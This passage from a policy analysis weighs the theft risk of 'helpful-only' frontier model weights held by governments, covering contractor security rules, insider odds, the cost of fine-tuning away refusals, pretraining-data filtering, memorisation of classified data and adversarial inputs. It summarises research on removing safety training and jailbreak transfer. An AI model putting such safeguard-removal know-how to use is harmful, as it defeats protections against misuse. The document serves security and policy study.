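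Self-assessments can also be badly wrong. The contractor MORSECORP gave itself 104 points out of 110 in 2021. An outside consultant later put its score at −142. Scores can be negative because each unmet requirement subtracts up to five points. MORSECORP agreed in 2025 to pay $4.6 million to settle the government's claims. In the disputed Accenture case, WIRED's sources said the company did not at first report the incident. It is not publicly known whether the 72-hour rule applied. Matt Triner, who runs the consultancy Hunter Strategy, told WIRED that contractors can fear losing contracts if they disclose a breach.

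These rules may not protect model weights even if everyone follows them fully, because most of them cover only government information, and a commercial model's weights may contain none.

| Rule | What it protects | Whether it covers weights |
|---|---|---|
| SP 800-171 and CMMC | Sensitive unclassified government information held by contractors | Only if the weights count as such information, or sit on the same system |
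| 72-hour reporting | The same information, and the contractor systems that hold it | A theft from one of those systems is probably reportable, whatever the thief took |
| Industrial security rules for cleared contractors | Classified information | Indirectly, because everything on a classified system gets that system's protection |
| Section 1513 of the fiscal 2026 defence authorisation act | AI that the Pentagon buys | Yes, once the Pentagon writes the requirements into contracts |

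The Pentagon's definition of protected information covers technical information with a military use if a contractor develops or receives it for a contract. Weights that a company has trained further on military data would probably qualify. The weights of an ordinary commercial model might not, and contracts solely for off-the-shelf products are exempt from both the DFARS clause and CMMC.

A helpful-only model falls between these cases. If a developer made it by leaving out the refusals and used no government data, it might contain nothing the rules were written to protect, even though it would be more dangerous than the ordinary version if stolen. A contracting officer could solve this by naming the weights in the contract and specifying how to guard them.

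Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act, which President Trump signed in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys. The framework must cover theft, tampering and insider threats, and the act's definition of the technology includes model weights. It must also build on existing programmes such as CMMC. Using CMMC would be quick, but its usual 110 requirements are meant to protect documents from ordinary intruders. Keeping out a determined state takes much more, as RAND's upper security levels indicate.

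### Cleared staff and air-gapped sites

Defenders of government custody can reply that a classified site may guard weights better than their developer does. It has armed guards and no internet connection, its staff have passed background checks, and anyone who steals from it risks years in prison. Anthropic says its own protections are not designed to stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable states. The November intruders got into several agencies' unclassified systems but reportedly did not touch classified ones.

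Against outsiders this is a good argument, because any thief would need someone to carry the file out.

The government's own testing gives some reason for doubt. At a hearing on 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner said that Anthropic's Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems", and attributed this to the head of the NSA. Later that month, a US official told the Associated Press that the model had found vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government systems within hours during an exercise with intelligence agencies, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time.

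The official's version is safer to rely on, though it comes from a single anonymous source. Neither he nor Warner explained what access the testers began with. If they started inside the networks, the result is little evidence of whether an outsider could cross an air gap. It would be more relevant to an insider with limited access, who could use such flaws to reach files that the site's rules do not allow them to open. The agencies can also fix any flaws the test found.

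Clearances are weaker protection than air gaps. Martin, Pho and Brinksman all held clearances. Williams had worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency from around 2007 to the mid-2010s (Uren, 2025, *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*). A background check examines a person's past and cannot reliably predict whether they will need money or fall out with an employer ten years later.

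These cases come from a very large group, though. About four million people have been eligible for access to US classified information in recent years. Suppose that 100 of them steal something important each year, mostly undetected. That is one in 40,000, so a site where 50 people could copy the weights would have about a 0.1% chance each year of losing them to an insider. But most people with clearances never handle anything that a foreign service would pay millions for. If those who do are 20 times as likely to steal, the chance rises to about 2.5%. The true figure is unknown, but this range includes the 1% assumed earlier for a government laboratory.

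The reply also applies to only some government copies, and much better to one at a site like Los Alamos than to one in a contractor's unclassified cloud. Even a copy at a very secure site adds to the total risk unless the developer deletes its own.

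## How much more a thief gains from a helpful-only copy

Premise 4 is that a thief gains more from a helpful-only copy than from an ordinary, safety-trained one. Premise 5 is that what the thief gains is not already freely available. Testing them requires comparing a stolen helpful-only model first with a stolen safety-trained model, then with the best open-weight model.

The developer's classifiers, monitoring and account checks don't apply to a stolen copy, whether it is an ordinary model or a helpful-only one. Premise 4 therefore rests on safety training alone, and the extra value of a helpful-only copy depends largely on how hard it is to remove an ordinary model's refusals.

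### What removing the refusals costs

In the best-known early example, from 2023, Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights. The computing cost less than $200, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026). Qi and colleagues weakened the safety training of models including OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo using as few as ten examples. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) puts the cost at under 20 cents. These models are now several generations old.

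Researchers have since tried to make refusals harder to remove, with little success. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reviewed their methods in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (August 2025). AISI concluded that a few dozen training examples and a few minutes were enough to undo the protections then available.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, explain why published claims for these protections often look better than that. Researchers who propose a defence tend to report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples. When other researchers attack the same defences, even the best fail after several hundred training steps (each a small adjustment to the weights). Casper and colleagues add that even an attack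 of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

A frontier model would cost more to alter because it is bigger. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Tunguz (2026), or 40 times as many as Llama 2-Chat 70B. If the cost grew in proportion to size, altering Kimi K3 would cost about $8,000, compared with $200 for Llama 2-Chat 70B. That is still trivial for anyone capable of stealing a frontier model.

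All these experiments used models that their developers had published or let customers fine-tune. No outsider has publicly reported trying this on stolen frontier weights, and the safety training of the newest closed models may be harder to remove. OpenAI's products are some evidence that it is not much harder. GPT-5.6-Cyber answers nearly all the advanced cybersecurity requests that GPT-5.6 Sol refuses. If OpenAI made GPT-5.6-Cyber by training Sol further, refusals on at least one subject can be trained out of a frontier model, though OpenAI had the advantage of its own data and engineers.

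### Whether the altered model works as well

A defender of premise 4 can reply that a thief who cheaply trains away the refusals could also damage the model's skill at chemistry or programming, because safety training and knowledge share the same weights. A developer making a helpful-only version can check for this damage using the original training data and a large set of tests, while a thief may not notice it.

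Casper and colleagues report that users have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, which suggests that people find such models worth having. But this is weak evidence of their value for dangerous work, because someone who wants a chatbot for crude jokes would not care if fine-tuning had made it slightly worse at organic chemistry.

Removal can also be incomplete, so the model still refuses occasionally, but this is more a nuisance than a barrier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, refused some of AISI's cyber tasks, mostly those that involved taking apart compiled software, and the testers got past these refusals with very little effort. An occasional refusal would matter more in a long task that the model carries out on its own, because it could stop the work halfway.

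Removing refusals also does not make a model more skilled, so a thief who steals a weak helpful-only model still has a weak model. When OpenAI prepared gpt-oss, its open-weight models of August 2025, it adversarially fine-tuned versions of them to see how dangerous they could become. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI reported that these versions did not reach its high capability thresholds.

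This reply is weak when the thief is a state, whose engineers could measure and repair the damage. It is stronger when the thief is a criminal group, which would probably test the altered model only on its intended tasks. Members of the public would have to use whatever altered versions other people posted.

### Thieves without the skill or the motive

Bengio and colleagues point out that many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards from an open-weight model. The same should be true of many people who end up with a stolen one.

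Some people who take or leak files without permission are not really thieves. The NSA employees who took classified files home, and the Mistral customer's employee who posted a model online, did not obviously intend to hurt anyone. If such a person keeps an ordinary model on a home computer and a teenage relative asks it for something dangerous, the model will probably refuse, but a helpful-only copy would answer. Refusals protect against this kind of accident, but they would not delay an intelligence service for long.

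Refusals protect much less once a file is circulating publicly, because only one downloader needs the skill to remove them. That person can then post the altered model for everyone else to download. Websites that host models can take altered copies down, and Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier for casual users, but motivated users will find the file elsewhere.

A criminal group falls somewhere in between. It may have nobody who knows how to train a model, but it can hire someone, as criminals already do for malware. Hiring costs money and adds a person who might talk to the police, so a helpful-only copy would save the group some money and some risk.

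### Models that never learned the dangerous material

The strongest technical challenge to premise 4 comes from work on pretraining data. If a developer removes text about a dangerous subject before training, the model never learns the subject. Removing the model's refusals would then expose very little, so theft of the helpful-only version would be only slightly more dangerous than theft of the ordinary one.

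*Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien and colleagues at AISI, the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, tested this on biology. The researchers used keywords to flag suspect documents in a pretraining dataset, then used a classifier to choose which ones to remove. They removed around 8–9% of the data, according to the University of Oxford (2025), and trained models from scratch on the rest. They compared these with models trained on the unfiltered data and with models that had the best available protections added afterwards.

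The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered ones on general tests but poorly on questions chosen as a stand-in for knowledge of biological threats. *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's summary of the work, describes how the team then tried to teach the models the missing subject by fine-tuning them on 300 million tokens (roughly 225 million words) of biorisk papers that experts had labelled. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, whereas earlier protections had generally failed after a few dozen. According to AISI, filtering can be more than ten times as effective against hostile fine-tuning as defences that developers add later.

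This would be a serious problem for premise 4 if frontier developers filtered thoroughly and filtering worked as well for them, but there are several reasons to doubt that.

- The models had about 7 billion weights, far fewer than a frontier model. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need much more extensive filtering.
- A model can look things up. The filtered models could still answer questions about biological threats when the researchers put a relevant document in the context. A thief with a good library could do the same, although an ignorant model may be worse at finding and judging the right documents.
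- Results differ by subject. Filtering seems to work for whole fields of science and not for narrow specialities, or for dispositions such as toxicity. Hacking is an awkward case because the knowledge needed to attack a computer is largely the knowledge needed to defend it.
- One implementation of filtering, applied to gpt-oss, turned out to be ineffective.

Newer evidence is mixed too. In October 2026, AISI reported that filtering in open-weight protein models, which work with biological sequences instead of ordinary text, was effective and selective but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning.

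Filtering the training data protects most against members of the public and criminal groups without scientists. They don't have 225 million words of expert-labelled papers to train the model on, and may not be able to tell a correct answer from one that only sounds correct. A state weapons programme has the papers and the experts, but it also needs the model less, since its scientists presumably know much of what the developer filtered out.

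Filtering is also less likely to make government copies safe, because an agency that asks for a helpful-only model usually wants help with dangerous subjects. A weapons laboratory, for example, would have little use for a model with no knowledge of explosives. Developers are therefore least likely to have filtered the copies that governments most want.

### What anyone can download

Premise 5 depends on how far open-weight models trail the frontier. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many tests into one index of general capability. In May 2026 it estimated that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones since January by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, which is about the distance from OpenAI's GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. The gap had widened slightly from Epoch's previous estimate, in October 2025, of three months and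 7 points.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, measured the gap in hacking ability, which is closer to what many thieves would want. It tested two Chinese models in two ways. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, graded from beginner to expert, on skills such as finding and exploiting flaws. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

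The second test was a set of simulated networks that a model had to attack without human help. The main one has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 only got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was already behind the best models when it was released. AISI gives these results less weight because there are fewer of them. In internal tests of models released in 2025, AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months, so open models were catching up in hacking even while the gap Epoch measures in general capability widened a little.

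Refusals are barely an obstacle for someone who uses these models. AISI encountered few, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits. So the public already has something close to a helpful-only model for hacking at the level of late 2025.

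V4-Pro is also cheaper to use. On short tasks that both models always solved, it cost 28 cents a task, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5, at the developers' advertised prices. A criminal group that only needs help with tasks like these has no reason to steal model weights.

In April 2026, AISI saw unusually large jumps in hacking ability from two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It warned that its estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones does not predict whether open models will repeat those jumps. Kimi K3, an open model, had not done so by July. It reached step 17 of the simulated network attack on average, against 28.5 for the most capable US models. It was also tested on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. It never managed the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine, while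 the best models managed it for 20 of the flaws on average. However, K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, which only a few closed models could do earlier in the year.

Other estimates of the lag vary. Using a different index, yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, found GLM-5.2 level with an OpenAI model from 3.4 months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models trailed by about seven months on a test of reading photographs of half-assembled furniture. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compared public tests with private ones, which developers cannot easily train for, and concluded that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Bengio and colleagues put the lag at about a year, citing an earlier version of Epoch's data. A range of three months to a year seems fair. Four months is a reasonable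 middle guess for general ability, though the lag may be longer for the most advanced hacking.

### How long the Los Alamos copy stayed ahead

The o3 weights that OpenAI took to Los Alamos allow a rough check on these numbers. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and delivered the weights in May. If open-weight models trailed by three months, as Epoch AI measured that October, one would have matched o3 around July.

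A second calculation gives a similar result. Epoch described the 7-point gap as similar to the one between o3 and GPT-5, so when GPT-5 came out in August 2025, an open model trailing it by the average gap would have been at about o3's level. If that is right, a thief who copied the weights on the day they arrived would have been ahead of the public for about two months, and would have lost that lead by the time the laboratory announced the installation on 28 August.

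The lag for a particular model can differ from these averages. If it was twice as long for o3, open models caught up around October 2025, and if it was a year, they caught up around April 2026. The index also measures general ability, so an open model could have matched o3 overall and still been worse at the physics the laboratory cared about.

The most capable version of Claude Gov in February 2026 was built on Sonnet 4.5. GLM-5.2 appeared in June and did as well as Opus 4.5, a stronger model than Sonnet 4.5, in AISI's simulated attacks. Someone who stole Claude Gov in February for hacking would therefore have had an advantage of about four months at most, leaving aside whatever its national security training had added. Governments tend to approve models slowly, so their copies are older and stealing one gives a shorter advantage.

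### How much of the window a helpful-only copy saves

The two comparisons can now go into one calculation. Let W be the window of advantage in days, counted from the moment the thief has the complete file, and let R be the number of days the thief needs to remove the refusals from an ordinary copy. A helpful-only copy is useful for all W days, and an ordinary one for W − R. The helpful-only copy therefore saves the thief a share of the window equal to

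R / W.

Suppose removal takes a week. Researchers report doing it in minutes, but a week leaves time to collect examples, test the result and try again. A week is 7/120, or about 6%, of a 120-day window.

| Time to remove refusals | 30-day window | 120-day window | 210-day window | 365-day window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| 7 days | 23% | 6% | 3% | 2% |
| 30 days | All of it | 25% | 14% | 8% |
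| 90 days | All of it | 75% | 43% | 25% |

The share becomes large when removal is slow or the window is short, and a short window is quite realistic. If the developer limits outgoing traffic so tightly that copying the file takes 100 days, only 20 of the 120 days remain, and a week is 35% of them. The share also grows if the agency's model was already three months old when the thief stole it. In these cases, though, the thief gains little from either copy.

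Developers would need better defences than they have now to make a model's safeguards slow to remove. If a thief needed three months to unlock a tamper-resistant model, stealing a helpful-only copy instead would save most of a four-month window, and premise 4 would be clearly true. Progress on tamper resistance would therefore strengthen the case against giving governments helpful-only models, because it would make the theft of an ordinary model much less dangerous.

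Premises 4 and 5 are in some tension. A longer window makes the theft more harmful, which supports premise 5, but it also makes a week's delay matter less in proportion. If a thief does harm h on each day of use, then the harm from a helpful-only copy is H = hW, and the harm from an ordinary copy is H₀ = h(W − R). The difference is hR, which doesn't depend on the length of the window as long as R is shorter than W.

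This affects what a government should ask for. If it will hold a copy on its own machines either way, choosing the helpful-only version adds only hR to the harm from a leak. If it could use the developer's servers instead, holding a helpful-only copy adds hW, about 17 times as much when R is 7 and W is 120. On these numbers, most of the risk comes from handing over a capable model's weights, and little comes from the missing refusals.

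### Where the simple calculation goes wrong

The 6% treats every day of the window as equally valuable. Early days are probably worth more, since the open models are still far behind and defenders have not yet fixed the flaws that the stolen model can find. If the advantage shrinks steadily to nothing over the window, the first week accounts for

1 − (1 − 7/120)², or about 11%

of the total.

Damage to the model could matter more than delay. The lead is 8 points by Epoch's figures, and open models close it in about four months. If removing the refusals cut the model's score by 2 points, the thief would lose a quarter of that lead, and open models would catch up about 30 days sooner. Together with the lost week, that would take 37 days out of 120, or 31% of the window. The 2 points are a guess, but a loss of that size might make a clean helpful-only version from the developer worth more to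 a thief than the low cost of removal suggests.

Unskilled thieves change the result even more. Suppose 20% of the expected harm would come from thieves who never remove the refusals or find anyone to do it for them. A helpful-only copy gives them the entire window. The average saving is then 0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 100%, or about 25%. The estimate depends much more on how much of the expected harm comes from thieves who can't get the refusals removed than on whether the others take a day or a week.

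Other corrections reduce the advantage of a helpful-only copy. A thief can practise on an open-weight model beforehand, so that R is close to zero when the stolen file arrives. An ordinary copy is also useful during that week for everything it doesn't refuse, which includes most programming. For some harms, the number of days doesn't matter. Someone who wants a single piece of advice about making a pathogen needs only one good answer before the window closes, and can get it from either copy.

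A state that stayed inside a contractor's system for years might steal every new model as it arrived. If a new one came every four months, the state would never lose its lead over the public. Bengio and colleagues make the related point that the risks of open releases can add up even when each looks acceptable on its own. Refusals would still delay such a state by only a week or so per model.

### The computing power needed to run a stolen model

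A thief also needs somewhere to run the model. For a model with N weights, stored at b bytes each, on chips with M bytes of memory, the minimum number of chips is

n = Nb / M.

The Nvidia H100, a common chip for running large models, has 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each needs at least 13 H100s, and one the size of Kimi K3 needs 35. Both also need some extra memory for the text they are processing. If each chip rents for $3 an hour, 35 chips cost about $2,500 a day, or $300,000 for a 120-day window. That is far more than any estimate of the cost of removing refusals.

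The hardware needed to run a stolen model is no obstacle for a state. The United States has roughly three-quarters of the world's computing power in large clusters of AI chips, and China has about 15%, according to Epoch figures that Gomes cites. Other countries have much less, but running one model takes dozens of chips, not thousands. A state like Russia could still use a stolen model itself, even if, as Banerjee argues, it could not make money by selling access because it lacks the hardware to compete with OpenAI on price.

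Export controls have not cut off the supply of chips either. Gomes describes a smuggling network that the US Justice Department broke up in 2025, after it had moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips in about seven months. At $30,000 a chip, that would be more than 5,000 chips, enough to run 150 copies of a model as large as Kimi K3.

A criminal group could afford to rent the hardware for a while, but it might leave payment records with the hardware's owner. The group would want a return on its money, and for many kinds of fraud and extortion a free open-weight model would work nearly as well as the stolen copy.

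Very few members of the public could run a leaked frontier model at home. Most would depend on someone else to host it, and whoever paid for that could easily afford to remove the refusals first. The people refusals would stop are therefore largely people who could not run the model anyway. This suggests the 20% assumed above is too high for the largest models. It may be about right for small models that run on a laptop, such as those a unit might carry in the field, because someone who found one would need no special hardware and the refusals might be the only obstacle.

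## What military training adds to a stolen model

The comparisons so far assumed that an agency's copy differs from the commercial model only in what it refuses to do. Training could also make a military variant more skilled at military tasks, and training on classified data can leave secrets in the weights. A thief with an ordinary model can remove its refusals in days, but has no comparably quick way to get the skill or the secrets.

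Suppose a navy trains a model on ten years of its own intelligence reports and sonar recordings. A rival state might come close to matching the model's skill at identifying submarines by training a public model on sonar recordings of its own. It could not get the contents of the reports that way, because no public model or text contains them.

| Change | What a thief needs to reproduce it | What ends its value |
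|---|---|---|
| Fewer refusals | A small set of examples and some rented chips | Open-weight models catch up |
| Skill at military tasks | Similar military data, and people who can judge the results | Open-weight models or rival militaries catch up |
| Secrets from classified data | The classified documents | The plans change, or the secrets come out anyway |

Secrets get into the weights only through training. If an analyst only pastes a classified report into a model's context, someone who later steals the weights won't get the report, though the logs of what users typed might contain it.

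### The plan to train on classified data

In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, the training would take place in accredited data centres, on a copy of the model. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it rarely and only with a clearance. Officials intended to try the method first on unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images.

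This plan would change the weights, and could put surveillance reports and battlefield assessments into them. However, the account comes from one unnamed defence official, and it is not public whether any such training has begun. Before this plan, according to The Decoder, language models on classified networks had read classified data but had not been trained on it. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) had already described AI companies as fine-tuning commercial models on military data, but military data need not be classified. OpenAI's government programme has offered "custom models for national security" on a limited basis since 2025, without specifying what is custom about them.

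The Pentagon has also been making more of its data available to AI. In January 2026, Hegseth gave the armed services and other parts of the department 30 days to submit catalogues of their data and said the policy covered intelligence data, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. A model can read such data without being trained on it, so the order does not establish that anyone will use the data for training.

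Training a model on classified data creates a security risk even if nobody steals the model. Engadget's *Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data* reports policy researcher Aalok Mehta's warning that such a model could reveal classified information to users without the right clearance. A document system can check a user's clearance before opening a file, but model weights don't store each document separately, so an agency would have to guard the whole model as strictly as the most sensitive document in its training data.

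### ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government

ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil on 31 August 2026. A defence official quoted in Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) called ChatGPT Mil "engineered in a way to be separate from the commercial model", probably referring to hosting, since the official was explaining why sensitive information needs a separate environment. A former official told Nextgov what preparing a model for the platform involves, and none of the steps listed requires new weights: finding computing power, keeping track of users and their security conditions, and compiling data.

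Public sources do not show whether ChatGPT Mil has different weights from the ordinary model. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) calls it a "custom version" of ChatGPT with safeguards "at the model and platform level". The company promises not to train its public or commercial models on data from GenAI.mil, which would still allow it to train a government-only model on that data. Fortune (2026) reports more broadly that the data stays in the military environment and is not used for training. OpenAI also agreed to lift many of its usual restrictions on users, according to iTnews' *Pentagon pushing AI companies to expand on classified networks*, a Reuters story. It could have done that through its terms, its settings or further training. All of this public information is consistent with an ordinary model running in a separate government cloud.

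The same goes for Grok for Government. The Department of War lists features such as a choice of reasoning modes, persistent projects, and reusable "playbooks" that store an organisation's knowledge, and does not mention the weights. The playbooks could well contain sensitive information, but products like this normally save it as text and add it to the context when a user needs it, so a thief who took only the weights would not get it.

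Reports of "military-tuned" frontier models in September 2026 appear to refer to these same products. The phrase comes from the subheading of an article by Vincent, who interviewed officials about the models on GenAI.mil, but the article does not attribute it to any of those officials. Eleven days earlier, Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, had called the models "approved versions". Under Secretary Michael said that military users of Palantir's Maven system preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Anthropic's models and found Grok faster than both, but users could have said the same about unmodified commercial models.

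Claude Gov is the clearest case of a frontier model with weights changed for national security work. Anthropic says it refuses less and better understands intelligence documents and languages important to national security. These improvements are in skills, and Anthropic has not said that it trained the model on classified data.

### What a model memorises

If a passage appears often enough in the training text, a model can end up storing it almost word for word, which researchers call memorisation. They usually test for it by giving the model the start of a passage and comparing its continuation with the original. The chance of reproducing a passage of n fragments exactly is

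P = p<sub>1</sub> × p<sub>2</sub> × … × p<sub>n</sub>,

where each p is the probability that the model gives to the correct next fragment. For a passage of 50 fragments, an average of 98.6% gives a chance of about one in two, while 90% gives about one in 200. A model can thus be very good at predicting a text and still hardly ever reproduce it.

Measured rates of memorization are high for famous books. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper et al., 2025) tested Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on 50-token passages. The model had a better than even chance of reproducing the passage for 42% of the first Harry Potter book, but for only 0.13% of *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous novel. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed et al., 2026) recovered about 96% of the same Harry Potter book, nearly word for word, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet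 after getting around its safeguards. It recovered 77% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70% from Grok 3 and only 4% from GPT-4.1.

These percentages probably overstate what a thief could recover from a single classified report, because popular books appear many times on the web. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks* (Kandpal et al., 2022) found that models generated a passage that appeared ten times in their training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini et al., 2022) estimated that a model with 6 billion weights had memorised at least 1% of its training data. The share rose with model size and with how often a passage was repeated.

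Training on a small classified dataset might also involve a lot of repetition, because developers often run small datasets through a model several times and analysts repeat the same names and judgements across reports. An earlier experiment is closer to this situation, although its model was tiny by today's standards. In *The Secret Sharer* (2019), Carlini and colleagues trained a network on Enron's emails and recovered three credit card or social security numbers from it in under an hour.

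Nobody has published the share of training text that can be recovered from a frontier model trained on intelligence reports. If an agency trained one on 100,000 reports and a thief could recover 0.1% of the text, the thief would have the equivalent of 100 reports, or 1,000 at 1%. Much of this text would be standard headings and abbreviations, since those repeat most. But it might also include the name of an informant who appears in dozens of reports, which could matter more than all the rest.

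A large model would have room to memorize many such reports. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris et al., 2025) estimates that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, a model with a trillion weights could store 450 gigabytes, while 100,000 reports of a thousand words each would take up about 0.6 gigabytes. Pretraining uses much of that capacity, but the reports would need very little of it.

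Word-for-word rates also leave out a more ordinary kind of disclosure, in which a model might reveal an assessment without quoting it. An agency would train a model on its reports so that users could ask about their contents, and a thief could ask the same questions. The answers might even go further than any single report. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, Garrett Lee of Broadcom, a technology company, imagines an AI system that combines maintenance, supply and deployment records to work out which units will soon have trouble, an assessment that no document contains. Lee's system reads the records, but a model trained on them might manage some of the same inference.

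The thief would have to work out which answers to believe. A model asked about a secret operation may invent a convincing answer, and it can easily get exact dates and places wrong. An intelligence service could check some answers against what it already knows and treat others as leads, but a criminal group would have little to check them against.

Khlaaf and colleagues doubt that guarding weights helps much, because attackers can extract training data, and even the weights themselves, by sending a model questions. They say building models only for military use would not solve this. The claim is too strong for weights. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini and colleagues, 2024), which they cite, recovered only a single layer from each of two small OpenAI models. They have a better case for training data, as the Harry Potter results show. But a foreign service cannot send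 questions to a model on a classified network unless it has someone inside. If it stole the weights, it could ask as many questions as it liked without being monitored.

### Studying a stolen copy

A thief can also learn how the model behaves. If an army uses a model to sort satellite images or rank warnings, an adversary with a copy can run thousands of invented cases through it and see which ones it rates as unimportant. The adversary could then arrange its forces to resemble those cases, or search for inputs that cause the model to make errors. It can do this testing offline, so the army gets no warning.

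A thief can learn a stolen model's tendencies from its weights, but predicting its answer to a commander on a given day is harder. That answer also depends on the instructions and documents the army gives the model, which the thief may not have. A model's output is usually partly random, and officers can overrule it.

Further training by a military makes a model's weights hard to get legitimately. If ChatGPT Mil runs on the same weights as the commercial ChatGPT, a foreign intelligence service can study much of its behaviour by buying a subscription. If an army uses an open-weight model unchanged, the service can download it. The service needs to steal the army's copy to study it closely only if the army has trained the model further.

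How much the thief needs the exact copy depends on how well misleading inputs developed on one model work on another. Khlaaf and colleagues wrote that researchers had repeatedly shown that attacks that transfer across all existing foundation models are always possible. Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, got less uniform results. Their inputs, developed on open models, got past refusals for about 87% of harmful requests to GPT-3.5, 47% to GPT-4 and 2% to Claude 2, counting a request as a success if any of several inputs worked.

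Later work has mostly found weaker transfer. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade et al., 2024) tested 13 open models and found that adversarial triggers did not transfer consistently. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer et al., 2024) tested misleading images on more than 40 models that take both pictures and text. The images rarely worked on models other than those used to make them, though they partly transferred between close relatives, such as copies of one model saved at different points in its training.

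These experiments measured whether a model drops its refusals, but an army would worry more about a model that mistakes a missile launcher for a lorry. Older image classifiers did badly on a test closer to this second problem. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot and colleagues (2017) altered pictures of handwritten digits to fool a substitute model they had trained, and a commercial classifier then misread 84% of the altered pictures. Reading digits is far simpler than judging a battlefield, so the figure is a poor guide to current systems.

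On this evidence, an unrelated public model is an unreliable stand-in for a military one, and a stolen copy is much more useful to an adversary. As long as the army runs the same weights, inputs that mislead the copy should also mislead the original, unless different instructions or filters prevent it. Updating the weights helps, but the Schaeffer results suggest that some inputs would still work after a small update, and an army that does not know about the theft has no particular reason to update sooner.

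### Who would want it, and for how long

A model trained for a navy would be of little direct use to an extortion gang, which has no submarines to identify, but the gang could sell the file to a government, much as Williams sold the exploits he stole from L3Harris to a Russian broker. One can also object that the model's knowledge goes out of date.

Some secrets lose their value faster than others. If a secret loses half its value every τ years, a fraction 2<sup>−t/τ</sup> is left after t years. A patrol schedule with a half-life of a week is almost worthless within months. A war plan with a half-life of two years keeps about 71% of its value after a year, and an informant's identity with a half-life of 20 years keeps about 97%. These half-lives are invented, but US classification rules make a similar distinction. Under the executive order of 2009, the government automatically declassifies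 most historical records after 25 years, while agencies can protect the identity of a human source even beyond 50.

Progress in open-weight models does not shorten any of these periods. A public model may match a stolen one at programming within four months and still contain no information about the informant. For secrets, the window of advantage is therefore a poor guide to how long the file will be useful.

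The harm from secrets in a stolen model is separate from the harm of missing refusals. An agency that trained an ordinary model on its classified reports would add this harm to a leak even if the model kept every refusal, because a thief could train away any refusal to discuss the reports. The harm therefore counts against training on classified data, whether or not the model is helpful-only. If the agency instead lets an ordinary model read the reports when it needs them, the harm from leaked secrets is close to zero when a thief gets only the weights.

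Training on classified data may also make theft less likely. The resulting weights would presumably be classified, so they would get the guards and isolated networks that a helpful-only model trained without government data might not. If this cut the yearly chance of a leak from 4% to 1%, the expected harm would rise only if the secrets made a leak more than four times as harmful. They probably would not if the weights leaked to criminals, but they easily could if the weights leaked to a rival state that could download a nearly as capable model a few months later anyway.

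## Measures that reduce the risk and what they cost

An agency should first see how much of its work an ordinary model can do, because a helpful-only model that is never made can't be stolen. If the agency still needs its own helpful-only weights, it can hold fewer copies, make them harder to steal, and make a leak easier to trace. Each measure has a drawback, usually less convenience or more dependence on the developer.

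### Getting the work done with an ordinary model

Granting permissions in the prompt and loosening external safeguards do not change the weights, so anyone who steals them gets an ordinary model, unless a forged government prompt is enough to unlock it.

This approach fails when the refusals come from the weights, as GPT-5.6 Sol's refusals of advanced cybersecurity requests mostly seem to. A unit that needs those requests answered has to get different weights or do the work by hand.

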